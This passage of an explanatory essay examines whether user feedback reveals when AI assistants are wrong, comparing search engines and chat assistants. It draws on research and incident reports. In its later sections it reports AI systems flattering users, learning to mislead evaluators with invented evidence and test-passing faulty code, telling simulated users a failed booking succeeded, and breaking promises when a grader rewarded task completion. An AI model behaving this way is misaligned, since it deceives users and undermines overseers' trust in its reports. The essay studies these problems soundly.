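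In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found far less feedback in the same collection. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labelled 17% as negative, 1% as positive and the other 82% as expressing no clear view of the previous answer. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Liu and colleagues counted any rephrasing or request for missing information as feedback. Nearly half of their WildChat messages also came from the fifth turn of a conversation or later. Software can also miss feedback, and the model that Liu and colleagues tested found only 36% of the feedback messages that people had marked. But when Peng and colleagues read a sample of the neutral messages themselves, 86% were simply new requests. Their 17% is probably the better estimate of how often people complain.

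A complaint is strong evidence that the answer it follows is wrong. In the table above, 25 of the 41 complaints (61%) follow wrong answers, although only 20% of all answers are wrong. But 175 of the 200 wrong answers draw no complaint, so the complaint rate can look reassuring while most mistakes go unnoticed.

Many complaints reflect what a particular user wants rather than whether the answer is correct. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback this way. The rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. If that share also held for Peng and colleagues' conversations, about 8% of follow-up messages would contain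 a complaint that applied to everyone, and some of those complaints would be about format or length.

Praise is rarer and harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models, many of the praised answers complied with requests the model should have refused. People also complain when a model rightly refuses a request.

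A reply alone is even weaker evidence of a good answer. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots that used different signals from earlier conversations to produce their responses. The chatbot whose signal was whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages get more replies.

### Learning from complaints

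Feedback is only useful for training if it contains something the model couldn't have worked out alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. The four kinds of error included replacing a name with a related but wrong one and reversing a condition in code. A model then tried to improve each answer, once with a complaint about the error and once without.

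| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answers. For real complaints, a model judged whether the revision dealt with the complaint, which favours revisions whose writer had read the complaint. The model's verdicts also agreed only weakly with those of human checkers.

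Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong model to judge which of two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. They looked at the cases in which only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem. For real complaints, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both, and 54% when the small one had. A provider that relies on an AI judge instead of its users may therefore lose information that only the users had. Chat has an advantage over search here, because a user who has run the code or measured the temperature can report what they learned.

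It is less clear how much of this survives training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on users' next messages, without ratings. For each word or part of a word in the original answer, they compared how likely the model was to write it before and after seeing the user's reply:

advantage of a word = log (probability after seeing the reply ÷ probability before)

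Training makes words with a positive advantage more likely and words with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the assistant wrote "96" with a probability of 0.6, and the cook replies that a thermometer shows 90 °C. If adding this reply to the model's input lowers the probability of "96" to 0.1, the advantage is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8, so training discourages that number in particular. The method depends on the model distinguishing correct replies from mistaken ones. If the probability of a right answer also falls when a user insists that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, training penalises that answer.

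The researchers started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations and dropped roughly 6,000 that had no follow-up message. After training on the other 14,000, four small open models changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Model | General chat (AlpacaEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
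| Olmo3-7B-SFT | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, comes closest of the three to measuring correctness. Its score changed the least for three of the four models, and by less than one point for all four. This makes sense because a model learns only one fact when a user corrects a boiling point, but learns a habit that helps with many requests when a user complains about ignored instructions.

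Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, letting the stronger model see the complaints improved the small models' scores on a set of short questions but lowered them on longer, more complex ones. One small model scored 31.8 on the longer questions, compared with 51.7 when the stronger model had rewritten the same answers without seeing the complaints. An AI judge gave these scores, so the criticism by Don-Yehiya and colleagues applies, but they tested revisions of single answers and did not retrain any models, so they haven't shown that the judge underrated Liu and colleagues' models.

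Peng and colleagues offer the best evidence that complaints carry information about correctness. They used 186,000 labelled replies to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. On a test of choosing correct answers, their larger model scored 65.6%, slightly above the 64.4% of the best conventional reward model they compared it with. It did worse than several conventional models on a test of general human preferences, but had a bigger lead on a test designed so that a longer or better-presented answer could be wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. The lead may also come from building the model on Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind most of its competitors.

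Their data also needed cleaning, because a small number of labels that are all wrong in the same direction can make a reward model much worse. They corrected 572 cases in which users had complained about a justified refusal, about 0.3% of the total. On a test where the right response was to refuse, the smaller reward model scored 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them.

Most feedback isn't very detailed either. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that the feedback researchers can use comes mostly from short retries and follow-ups. From a bare "try again", as from a thumbs-down, researchers can learn that the user was dissatisfied but little about what was wrong with the answer.

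### Finding the step that failed

As Dai and colleagues point out, a thumbs-down on the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose the assistant tells the cook that water boils at 100 °C at 3,000 metres, and the cook gives a thumbs-down. The assistant may have dropped the altitude when it rewrote the question as a search, kept the altitude but retrieved only pages about sea level, or retrieved a page that gives 90 °C and miscopied the number.

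Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. In *User Debug Mode*, people could change how the assistant split the question, rate the pages it retrieved and edit its draft. In *Shadow User Mode*, a personal AI agent would learn someone's preferences and give this detailed feedback on their behalf. A *feedback store* would let users share their corrections and possibly earn money from them. The paper describes these ideas but does not test them in an experiment.

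The diagnosis is right about a thumbs-down on its own, but a provider can also log each search the assistant ran, each passage it retrieved and the text it wrote. When a user complains about an answer of 100 °C, an engineer or a program can find in the log that the search query never mentioned the altitude. If the cause isn't obvious, the provider can rerun the process with one step corrected. If adding the altitude to the query changes the answer to 90 °C, the fault was in the query. If it doesn't, the provider can next test the process by supplying the right passage.

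Users sometimes also show where the fault is. "You used a page about sea level" suggests a retrieval error, and a pasted error message may identify the line of code that failed. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method goes further by assigning blame to individual words, but only those in the written answer.

So tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it is largely an engineering problem. It takes work, because somebody has to know what each step should have produced, and two faults can occur together. But once the provider knows that the answer was wrong, it can do this work without further help from the user. If nobody notices the error, the log is just as complete, but the provider has no reason to read it.

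The proposed remedies don't solve that problem. User Debug Mode asks people to inspect several steps, but most don't open even one source. The few who inspected them would probably be experts or enthusiasts, and if the feedback store paid them, they would start to resemble Google's raters. Their feedback could be valuable, but it would no longer be a by-product of ordinary use. Shadow User Mode would produce plenty of feedback, but from another language model. The agent could learn that its user likes short answers, but it couldn't take a physical measurement to check whether an answer is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results also suggest that AI judges often miss the errors that a model needed a person to point out.

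### Coming back

A user's decision to return reflects many earlier answers. If someone gets 30 answers a week and notices a quarter of the errors, they will notice an average of 1.5 errors a week when the assistant is 80% accurate and 0.75 when it is 90% accurate. Even if no single answer prompts a complaint, that difference could affect whether the person keeps using the product.

In search, success and loyalty seem to go together. *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2011) followed a large group of search engine users through their logs. Among people with stable habits, recent changes in how often their searches satisfied them correlated moderately with changes in how often they returned. Among the others, satisfaction and return rose and fell together. Some of the effects were stronger for a smaller search engine than for the market leader. These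 findings concern users' satisfaction, not whether the information they found was correct.

People who switch to a competitor may be more informative than people who visit less, but a provider can rarely observe the switch. Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues studied switching at the Russian search engine Yandex, which could observe it only among people who used its browser or toolbar (*Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*). They trained a model on 224,000 sessions from people who sometimes switched, then used it to predict how likely a switch was in anyone's session. The model relied mainly on the text of the queries and the number of sessions the person had that day.

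Researchers tested the predicted switching rate in eight experiments with real users, each comparing Yandex with a version that experts expected to be better or worse.

| Measure | Right direction | Wrong direction | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted switching | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Abandonment rate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Sessions per user, the measure closest to a return visit, never moved in the wrong direction when quality changed, but it usually failed to detect the change. In one experiment, Yandex gave people a year-old ranking algorithm, and the number of sessions didn't change significantly. People's habits change slowly, so a provider may need a long or very large test to detect even a substantial loss of quality from return visits.

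An early version of the switching measure counted clicks on advertisements and on special results such as images. An improvement to the special results looked like a decline in quality on this measure, because the new design had changed what people could click. Comparisons between a results page and an AI Overview have the same weakness, which is why the missing clicks in Agarwal and Sen's study can be read in opposite ways.

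Switching isn't always a bad sign. Arkhipova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which poor results caused 57% of switches, while another 26% came from people who wanted to verify what they had found or learn more. A cook who reads "90 °C" in one assistant might sensibly check it in another. The first provider would see only that the cook left, and if its answer was wrong, the second provider would be the one to find out.

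### Who gets the blame

Loyalty should arguably depend more on correctness for assistants than for search engines. If the cook finds 96 °C on a camping blog and the lentils stay hard, the cook blames the blog and keeps using Google. If an assistant gave the same figure in its own words, the cook can blame only the assistant. Its provider loses the cook's trust, and so has a stronger commercial reason to be accurate.

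Neither Hu and colleagues nor Arkhipova and colleagues can confirm this, since both worked from search logs, which don't record whom people blame. But the argument can be written in the same terms as before:

correctness-sensitivity of returning = share of errors discovered × drop in the return rate after a discovery

Suppose that discovering an error makes people 20 percentage points less likely to return to an assistant the following week, but only two points less likely to return to a search engine. If people discover a quarter of the errors, the correctness-sensitivity is 0.05 for the assistant and 0.005 for the search engine. If the question is about a treatment for back pain and people discover only 1% of the errors, the assistant's figure falls to 0.002, which is lower than the search engine's figure for errors that are easy to discover. People who blame the assistant for an error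 are less likely to return, but blame doesn't help them discover errors. They may discover a smaller share of errors with an assistant than with a search engine, because a single answer doesn't show that sources disagree.

Users may also think they have found an error when the answer is right. A user who is certain that water always boils at 100 °C will think the assistant is wrong when it says 90 °C at high altitude. On health questions, where White found that searchers leaned towards "yes", an assistant that correctly says a remedy doesn't work may lose people who believe it does. The more readily users blame the assistant, the more of them its provider loses by giving these correct answers.

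Citations could move some of the blame from the assistant back to the source. If the assistant links its 96 °C figure to the camping blog, the cook can blame the blog, as with a search result. AI Overviews are between search results and chat answers, because Google's model writes the summary but the page shows other people's websites beside it.

If a provider later found that an answer was wrong, it could tell everyone who had received it. Users would then learn of a larger share of errors, which would make return visits better evidence of accuracy. But the provider would lose some return visits by admitting mistakes that most users would never have noticed.

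## Selecting existing pages and writing text that wins approval

The arithmetic so far estimates how well users' reactions separate an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, assuming the answers stay fixed. But a provider that trains on those reactions also changes the answers. A search engine has much less power to do this, because other people write the pages it ranks.

### What training can change

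A search engine that learns from clicks can move the camping blog that gives 96 °C above or below the physics page that gives 90 °C, but it can't make the blog sound more certain or add a friendly greeting to the physics page. It has a little influence over how each page looks because it chooses which extract to show. If people like the blog's title, the engine may wrongly promote the blog, but it can't show anything worse than the worst existing page.

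Training a language model changes the text itself. If people rate confident answers highly, the model can learn to drop "about" and "probably" from everything it writes. It can also learn to write longer answers if people prefer them, or to agree with what people say. Suppose the cook writes, "Water boils at 100 °C everywhere, so why are my lentils still hard?" A ranker can confirm the mistake only by showing existing pages that share it, but an assistant can write the cook a new reply that confirms it and blames the lentils. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong.

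A model's agreement can also depend on who is asking. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. With a profile of the user directly before the message, the models wrongly went along with the user about seven percentage points more often. The models were not trained on approval between the two conditions, so the profile increased flattery separately from such training, though ratings could reinforce the effect.

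### Choosing the best of ten

A simple model shows how much the freedom to change style might matter. Give each answer a score for correctness, C, and a score for appeal, A, which covers tone, length, confidence and agreement. Users' approval is the sum:

approval = C + A

We assume the two scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_A. A system compares ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest approval. The gain in correctness follows in four steps.

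1. The standard deviation of approval is √(σ_C² + σ_A²).
2. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval is on average 1.54 × √(σ_C² + σ_A²) above that of a typical candidate.
3. Correctness contributes σ_C² ÷ (σ_C² + σ_A²) of the variance in approval. For normal distributions, the same fraction of the winner's lead comes from correctness, on average.
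4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3, then dividing by σ_C to express the gain in standard deviations of correctness, gives

gain in correctness = 1.54 ÷ √(1 + σ_A² ÷ σ_C²)

If correctness and appeal have equal variance, correctness rises by 1.54 ÷ √2, or about 1.09 standard deviations. If appeal has nine times the variance of correctness, correctness rises by 1.54 ÷ √10, or about 0.49 standard deviations, while appeal rises by 1.46 of its own standard deviations.

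The ten candidates could be pages that a ranker compares or drafts that a language model writes. Pages by ten authors may give several different boiling points, but ten drafts from one model often give the same answer, right or wrong, in different styles. Appeal therefore probably makes up more of the variation among drafts than among pages. This is a guess about typical cases, since pages with lurid headlines also differ a great deal in appeal.

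Even with the higher variance, correctness still rises. If the model is right, a provider that selects on biased approval improves its assistant more slowly but doesn't make it worse. However, this depends on the assumption that correctness and appeal are independent. When a user holds a false belief, a correct answer has to contradict it, which may make it less appealing. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, then

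gain in correctness = 1.54 × (σ_C + ρσ_A) ÷ √(σ_C² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Cσ_A)

With nine times the variance in appeal, correctness falls instead of rising once its correlation with appeal drops below −1/3. At a correlation of −0.5, it falls by 0.29 standard deviations.

The model also leaves out the effect of repeated selection. A ranker will choose from much the same pages tomorrow, but a provider can train its assistant to write more answers like the winner, then draw ten new drafts and choose again. Each round can push the style further, while correctness is limited by what the assistant knows or can work out. A bell curve is also a poor description of correctness, because many answers are simply right or wrong.

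Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that needs no bell curves. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's preferences.) For any trait of an answer, choosing the best of N drafts changes the trait's average level by

N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's drafts that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. Selection therefore amplifies whatever is unusually common among the highest-scoring drafts.

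To see whether agreement is such a trait, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models, which predict approval. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but endorsements scored higher for roughly 30–40%. Choosing the highest-scoring response from more drafts produced more sycophancy on that 30–40% and more corrections on the rest.

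### Pages written for the ranker

Web pages also change to win approval. Publishers use search engine optimisation to make their pages rank higher and attract clicks. Some of it is useful, such as giving a page a clear title that contains the words people search for. Some is deceptive, such as buying links or promising something in the title that the page doesn't deliver. The content farms described in the first section are an extreme example. Although the ranker doesn't write these pages, it gives publishers a reason to write them.

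Search engines respond by ignoring links they classify as fake, lowering the rank of whole sites and sometimes replacing a publisher's title with their own. Google's trustworthiness score and its measure of how long people stay on a page also limit how much a publisher can gain from a misleading title, but publishers then look for other weaknesses.

The objection is correct that both kinds of text adapt. They adapt under different conditions, though.

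| | Web pages | An assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts the text | Many publishers with different aims | One provider, through training |
| What guides them | Their own traffic and rank, without the ranking formula | The exact score that training maximises |
| How fast | Typically days to months per attempt | Thousands of training steps in a day or two |
| Who can correct it | The engine can demote a page but can't edit it | The provider can change the score or restore an older model |

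The middle rows show disadvantages for assistants. A publisher has to guess what will raise a page's ranking, whereas training adjusts the model directly towards a higher score. Many publishers don't compete for clicks. A physics department may have written its page for its own students, and a ranker can still learn to rank that page highly. By contrast, all of an assistant's answers come from the same trained model.

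Assistants have the advantage in the last row. A search company has to fight publishers who profit from manipulating its rankings, but an assistant's provider controls both the model that writes the answers and how those answers are scored. It can stop rewarding a bad habit once it notices the habit and is willing to lose some approval.

### When companies trained on approval

Meta ran the clearest public experiment on real users. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety together. As with the best-of-ten model, they repeatedly generated drafts, four at a time, and trained on the highest-scoring one. They gave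 randomly chosen groups of users three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. People tend to add hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the replies also became more likely to end the conversation for no reason. In one exchange, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said "bye" to a user typing gibberish. The helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%.

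About one reply in a thousand got a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the chatbot's answers became less accurate. Their reward model predicted changes in how often real users gave hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but they found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

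*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that its developers trained directly on users' behaviour, partly because a system can learn to exploit errors in a reward model's predictions of approval. Watch time rose by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% when they used a reward model. Direct feedback avoids those prediction errors, but users can still approve of something incorrect. A recommender also picks from existing videos, so it can't learn to win approval by adding something to them, such as a friendly goodbye.

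The best-known failure was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

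Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user test despite the testers' concerns, finished releasing the update on April 25 and started withdrawing it three days later.

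This is an example of the bias described in the first section, since a larger test would only have shown with more certainty that users liked the update. But the episode isn't a clean experiment on ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurement of factual accuracy. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the days when it realised something was wrong. Users can complain about flattery once enough of them have seen it, but it is harder for them to complain about a factual error such as a wrong boiling point.

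OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it does less to reduce errors they never discover.

### Evaluators who approved more errors

An older experiment did measure correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models of that time to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgments of similar answers or on general votes comparing chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

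Approval rose but correctness barely changed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each additional approval adds one mistaken verdict if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. If accuracy stayed constant, the extra approval of wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the change in approvals and the change in mistaken verdicts.

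| Change after training, in percentage points of all answers | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | Approved and wrong | Approved and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Questions, reward from chatbot votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | 0 |

In programming, almost all the additional approval went to wrong programs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the first reward, evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

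Users' sensitivity to correctness therefore isn't fixed. A provider may start with a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well and, by training on it, produce errors that the signal no longer catches. The problem is weaker in search, where publishers can also learn to write convincing nonsense but the ranker isn't trained to write it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what an assistant might learn from repeated training on ratings, using language models to play the users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations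 from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

In a scenario based on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated everyone else normally, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Such behaviour might not show up at all in an average over all users. A search ranker could not do exactly the same thing, but one that personalises results could show worse pages to the same 2% of users.

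The experiment shows what behavior training can produce if some users reward it. The researchers wrote the scenarios and simulated the ratings, so the results don't show how often this happens with real people.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Work from 2026 makes it less certain that models learn flattery because people reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three sets of human preferences and found that people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, since users are often right.

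The gap is much larger than average for some kinds of claims. On Chatbot Arena, it grew from 8.6 to 23.4 points when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. In a dataset from a study of diverse values, with annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning the annotators slightly preferred disagreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. The contrast between the two datasets fits this, though they differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, usage signals are especially prone to this bias, because they almost always come from the person who asked, whereas Google's raters judge other people's queries.

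Sycophancy may also be largely in place before a model is trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

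In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models before fine-tuning rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but that every later version did. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that untuned models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure, more than after fine-tuning. Untuned models often write garbled conversations, so the two teams may have measured different things.

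Neither result rules out live ratings as a cause. Yang and colleagues studied published preference datasets, and the fine-tuning examples often came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training. But the results do show that a provider can't assume its assistant was neutral before live ratings began, or that it will become neutral if they stop.

### Verified answers as a counterweight

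Being able to write new text is also a large advantage, because an assistant isn't limited to the best existing page. Suppose the cook is staying in a hut at 3,450 metres and no page gives the boiling point there. A ranker can at best find a nearby figure or a formula. An assistant can calculate the air pressure, work out a boiling point of about 88.5 °C and check that the same method gives 100 °C at sea level. If its first attempt fails that check, it can correct the mistake before the cook sees the answer.

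For code and mathematics, providers can reward such success with the automatic checks described earlier, whether or not anyone finds the answer charming. In the best-of-ten model, this means adding verified correctness to the score:

score = approval + w × C = (1 + w) × C + A

The table shows the gain in correctness, in standard deviations, when the checker has a weight w of 2.

| | Approval alone | With verified correctness |
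|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | +1.09 | +1.46 |
| Appeal has nine times the variance | +0.49 | +1.09 |
| Same, with a correlation of −0.5 | −0.29 | +0.77 |

A sufficiently strong check can turn a loss into a gain without making users any better at spotting errors. Selecting from ten drafts can achieve at most 1.54. A provider that adds ratings without strengthening the other rewards effectively lowers the check's weight, much as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-4o's primary signal. A safer design would let ratings decide only between drafts that have already passed the check. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which hearts would count only for replies with a high helpfulness score.

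All this assumes that the checker measures correctness. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a verifier favours wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favours them may be faithfully reproducing people's preferences. A bad test is easier to fix than people's preferences, but until someone fixes it, a model can learn to exploit it during training, as happened with the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

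Models may also learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and that leadership wants the task finished at any cost. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a coding task.

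The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise. A late version did so 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model may aim for whatever a flawed grader would accept as correct. These versions were never released to the public, and the experiment concerned an automatic grader, so it doesn't show that users' ratings have the same effect.

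Training on verified answers does not necessarily reduce flattery elsewhere, either. Yang and colleagues tested three models, two of which had a final stage of such training. Sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were a few points or less, but one model's agreement with users on matters of opinion rose by 11.7 points. Exercises with known answers may rarely include a user who insists on the wrong one. A provider could add such exercises. For example, it could have a simulated cook insist on 100 °C and reward the assistant only if it keeps to 90 °C.

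A program can check the boiling point this way, but the same reply may also advise the cook on whether to soak the lentils, how to settle an argument about the menu and whether to worry about a headache at altitude. The system can still use the cook's approval to judge that advice.

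## Experiments comparing people who use search with people who use an assistant

Researchers can test whether people are more satisfied with the tool that helps them get more answers right. They can give people tasks with known answers, randomly assign each person to a search engine or an assistant, and record both accuracy and satisfaction. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment with AI Overviews measured satisfaction but not accuracy.

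Even such a trial may not measure correctness-sensitivity, which requires comparing reactions to right and wrong answers from the same tool.

### Choosing between two cars

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial at Microsoft Research. The trial is now dated because its assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the first months of ChatGPT, and answered from its training data, without citations or follow-up conversation. It is still unusually informative because the researchers knew in advance where the model was likely to be wrong.

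In one experiment, researchers asked 90 Americans, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five rounds, participants chose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one that had more cargo space for its length when the rear seats were folded down. Some participants could use only a list of links from Bing, and the others could use only an assistant.

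In the first four rounds, the cars were popular models that GPT-3.5 usually got right. The fifth round was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, so it appeared to have the least space when it actually had the most.

| | Bing links | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per round | 2.5 | 1.9 |
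| Right choices, first four rounds | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, fifth round | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference in the first four rounds was not statistically significant. The assistant's users sent fewer queries but included more in each, often asking for the whole comparison at once. The two groups rated their results about equally reliable, although many in the assistant group had just received a wrong answer.

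Over all five rounds, searchers chose correctly about 92% of the time and the assistant's users about 86%. Even so, the assistant's users rated their satisfaction 1.31 points higher, about a third of the scale's range. By the rule in the first section, even if ratings had followed correctness as closely as the sharp signal there, searchers would have needed a lead of about 48 percentage points in accuracy to match the assistant's satisfaction ratings. If ratings had followed correctness only as closely as the weak thumbs-up, no lead in accuracy would have made the ratings equal.

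The logs from the fifth round show what people did with wrong answers. Of the 51 people with the assistant, 27 ended up with a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got right answers and chose the right car. If we count acting on an answer as a favourable signal, its correctness-sensitivity was 1 − 1 = 0. (With only 27 wrong answers, the true figure could be as high as about 0.1.)

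Nobody who saw a suspiciously small figure for cargo space asked about it again. People who avoided the error did so mainly through how they asked. Among people who sent one query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got only right answers.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

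In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make such errors visible. They gave 120 people an assistant based on GPT-3, an older model that reported a probability for each word or number it wrote. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, with the more probable measurements marked in green. The first two rounds were easy, and the third was again likely to produce an error.

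| | Plain answers | Red marks only | Red and green marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, third round | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Rating of reliability, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The marks worked because people sent follow-up queries. Among those who began the third round by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with marks sent a useful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without.

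Accuracy in the hard round more than doubled, but ratings stayed flat or fell. None of the falls was statistically significant, so they don't show that people disliked the marks. But people clearly didn't give higher ratings for them, and a provider choosing among the three designs by average rating would have had no reason to pick either of the more accurate ones. Similar highlighting did lower trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

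### Other tasks and newer models

Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, also used GPT-3.5. They gave 95 people three tasks and marked each out of 10.

- On a simple fact, the name and age of the first woman in space, everyone with the chatbot got full marks and the Google group averaged 8.19.
- When asked for five websites that sell flights between two cities, both groups scored above 9.7. But if an answer had to link to that particular route, Google won by 8.88 to 5.00.
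- On checking three statements from a news article, Google won by 8.37 to 5.83.

One of the three statements gave the wrong closing date for a climate summit. The chatbot confirmed the wrong date when the researchers asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right one when they asked when the summit was held. About 71% of the chatbot group marked the statement as true.

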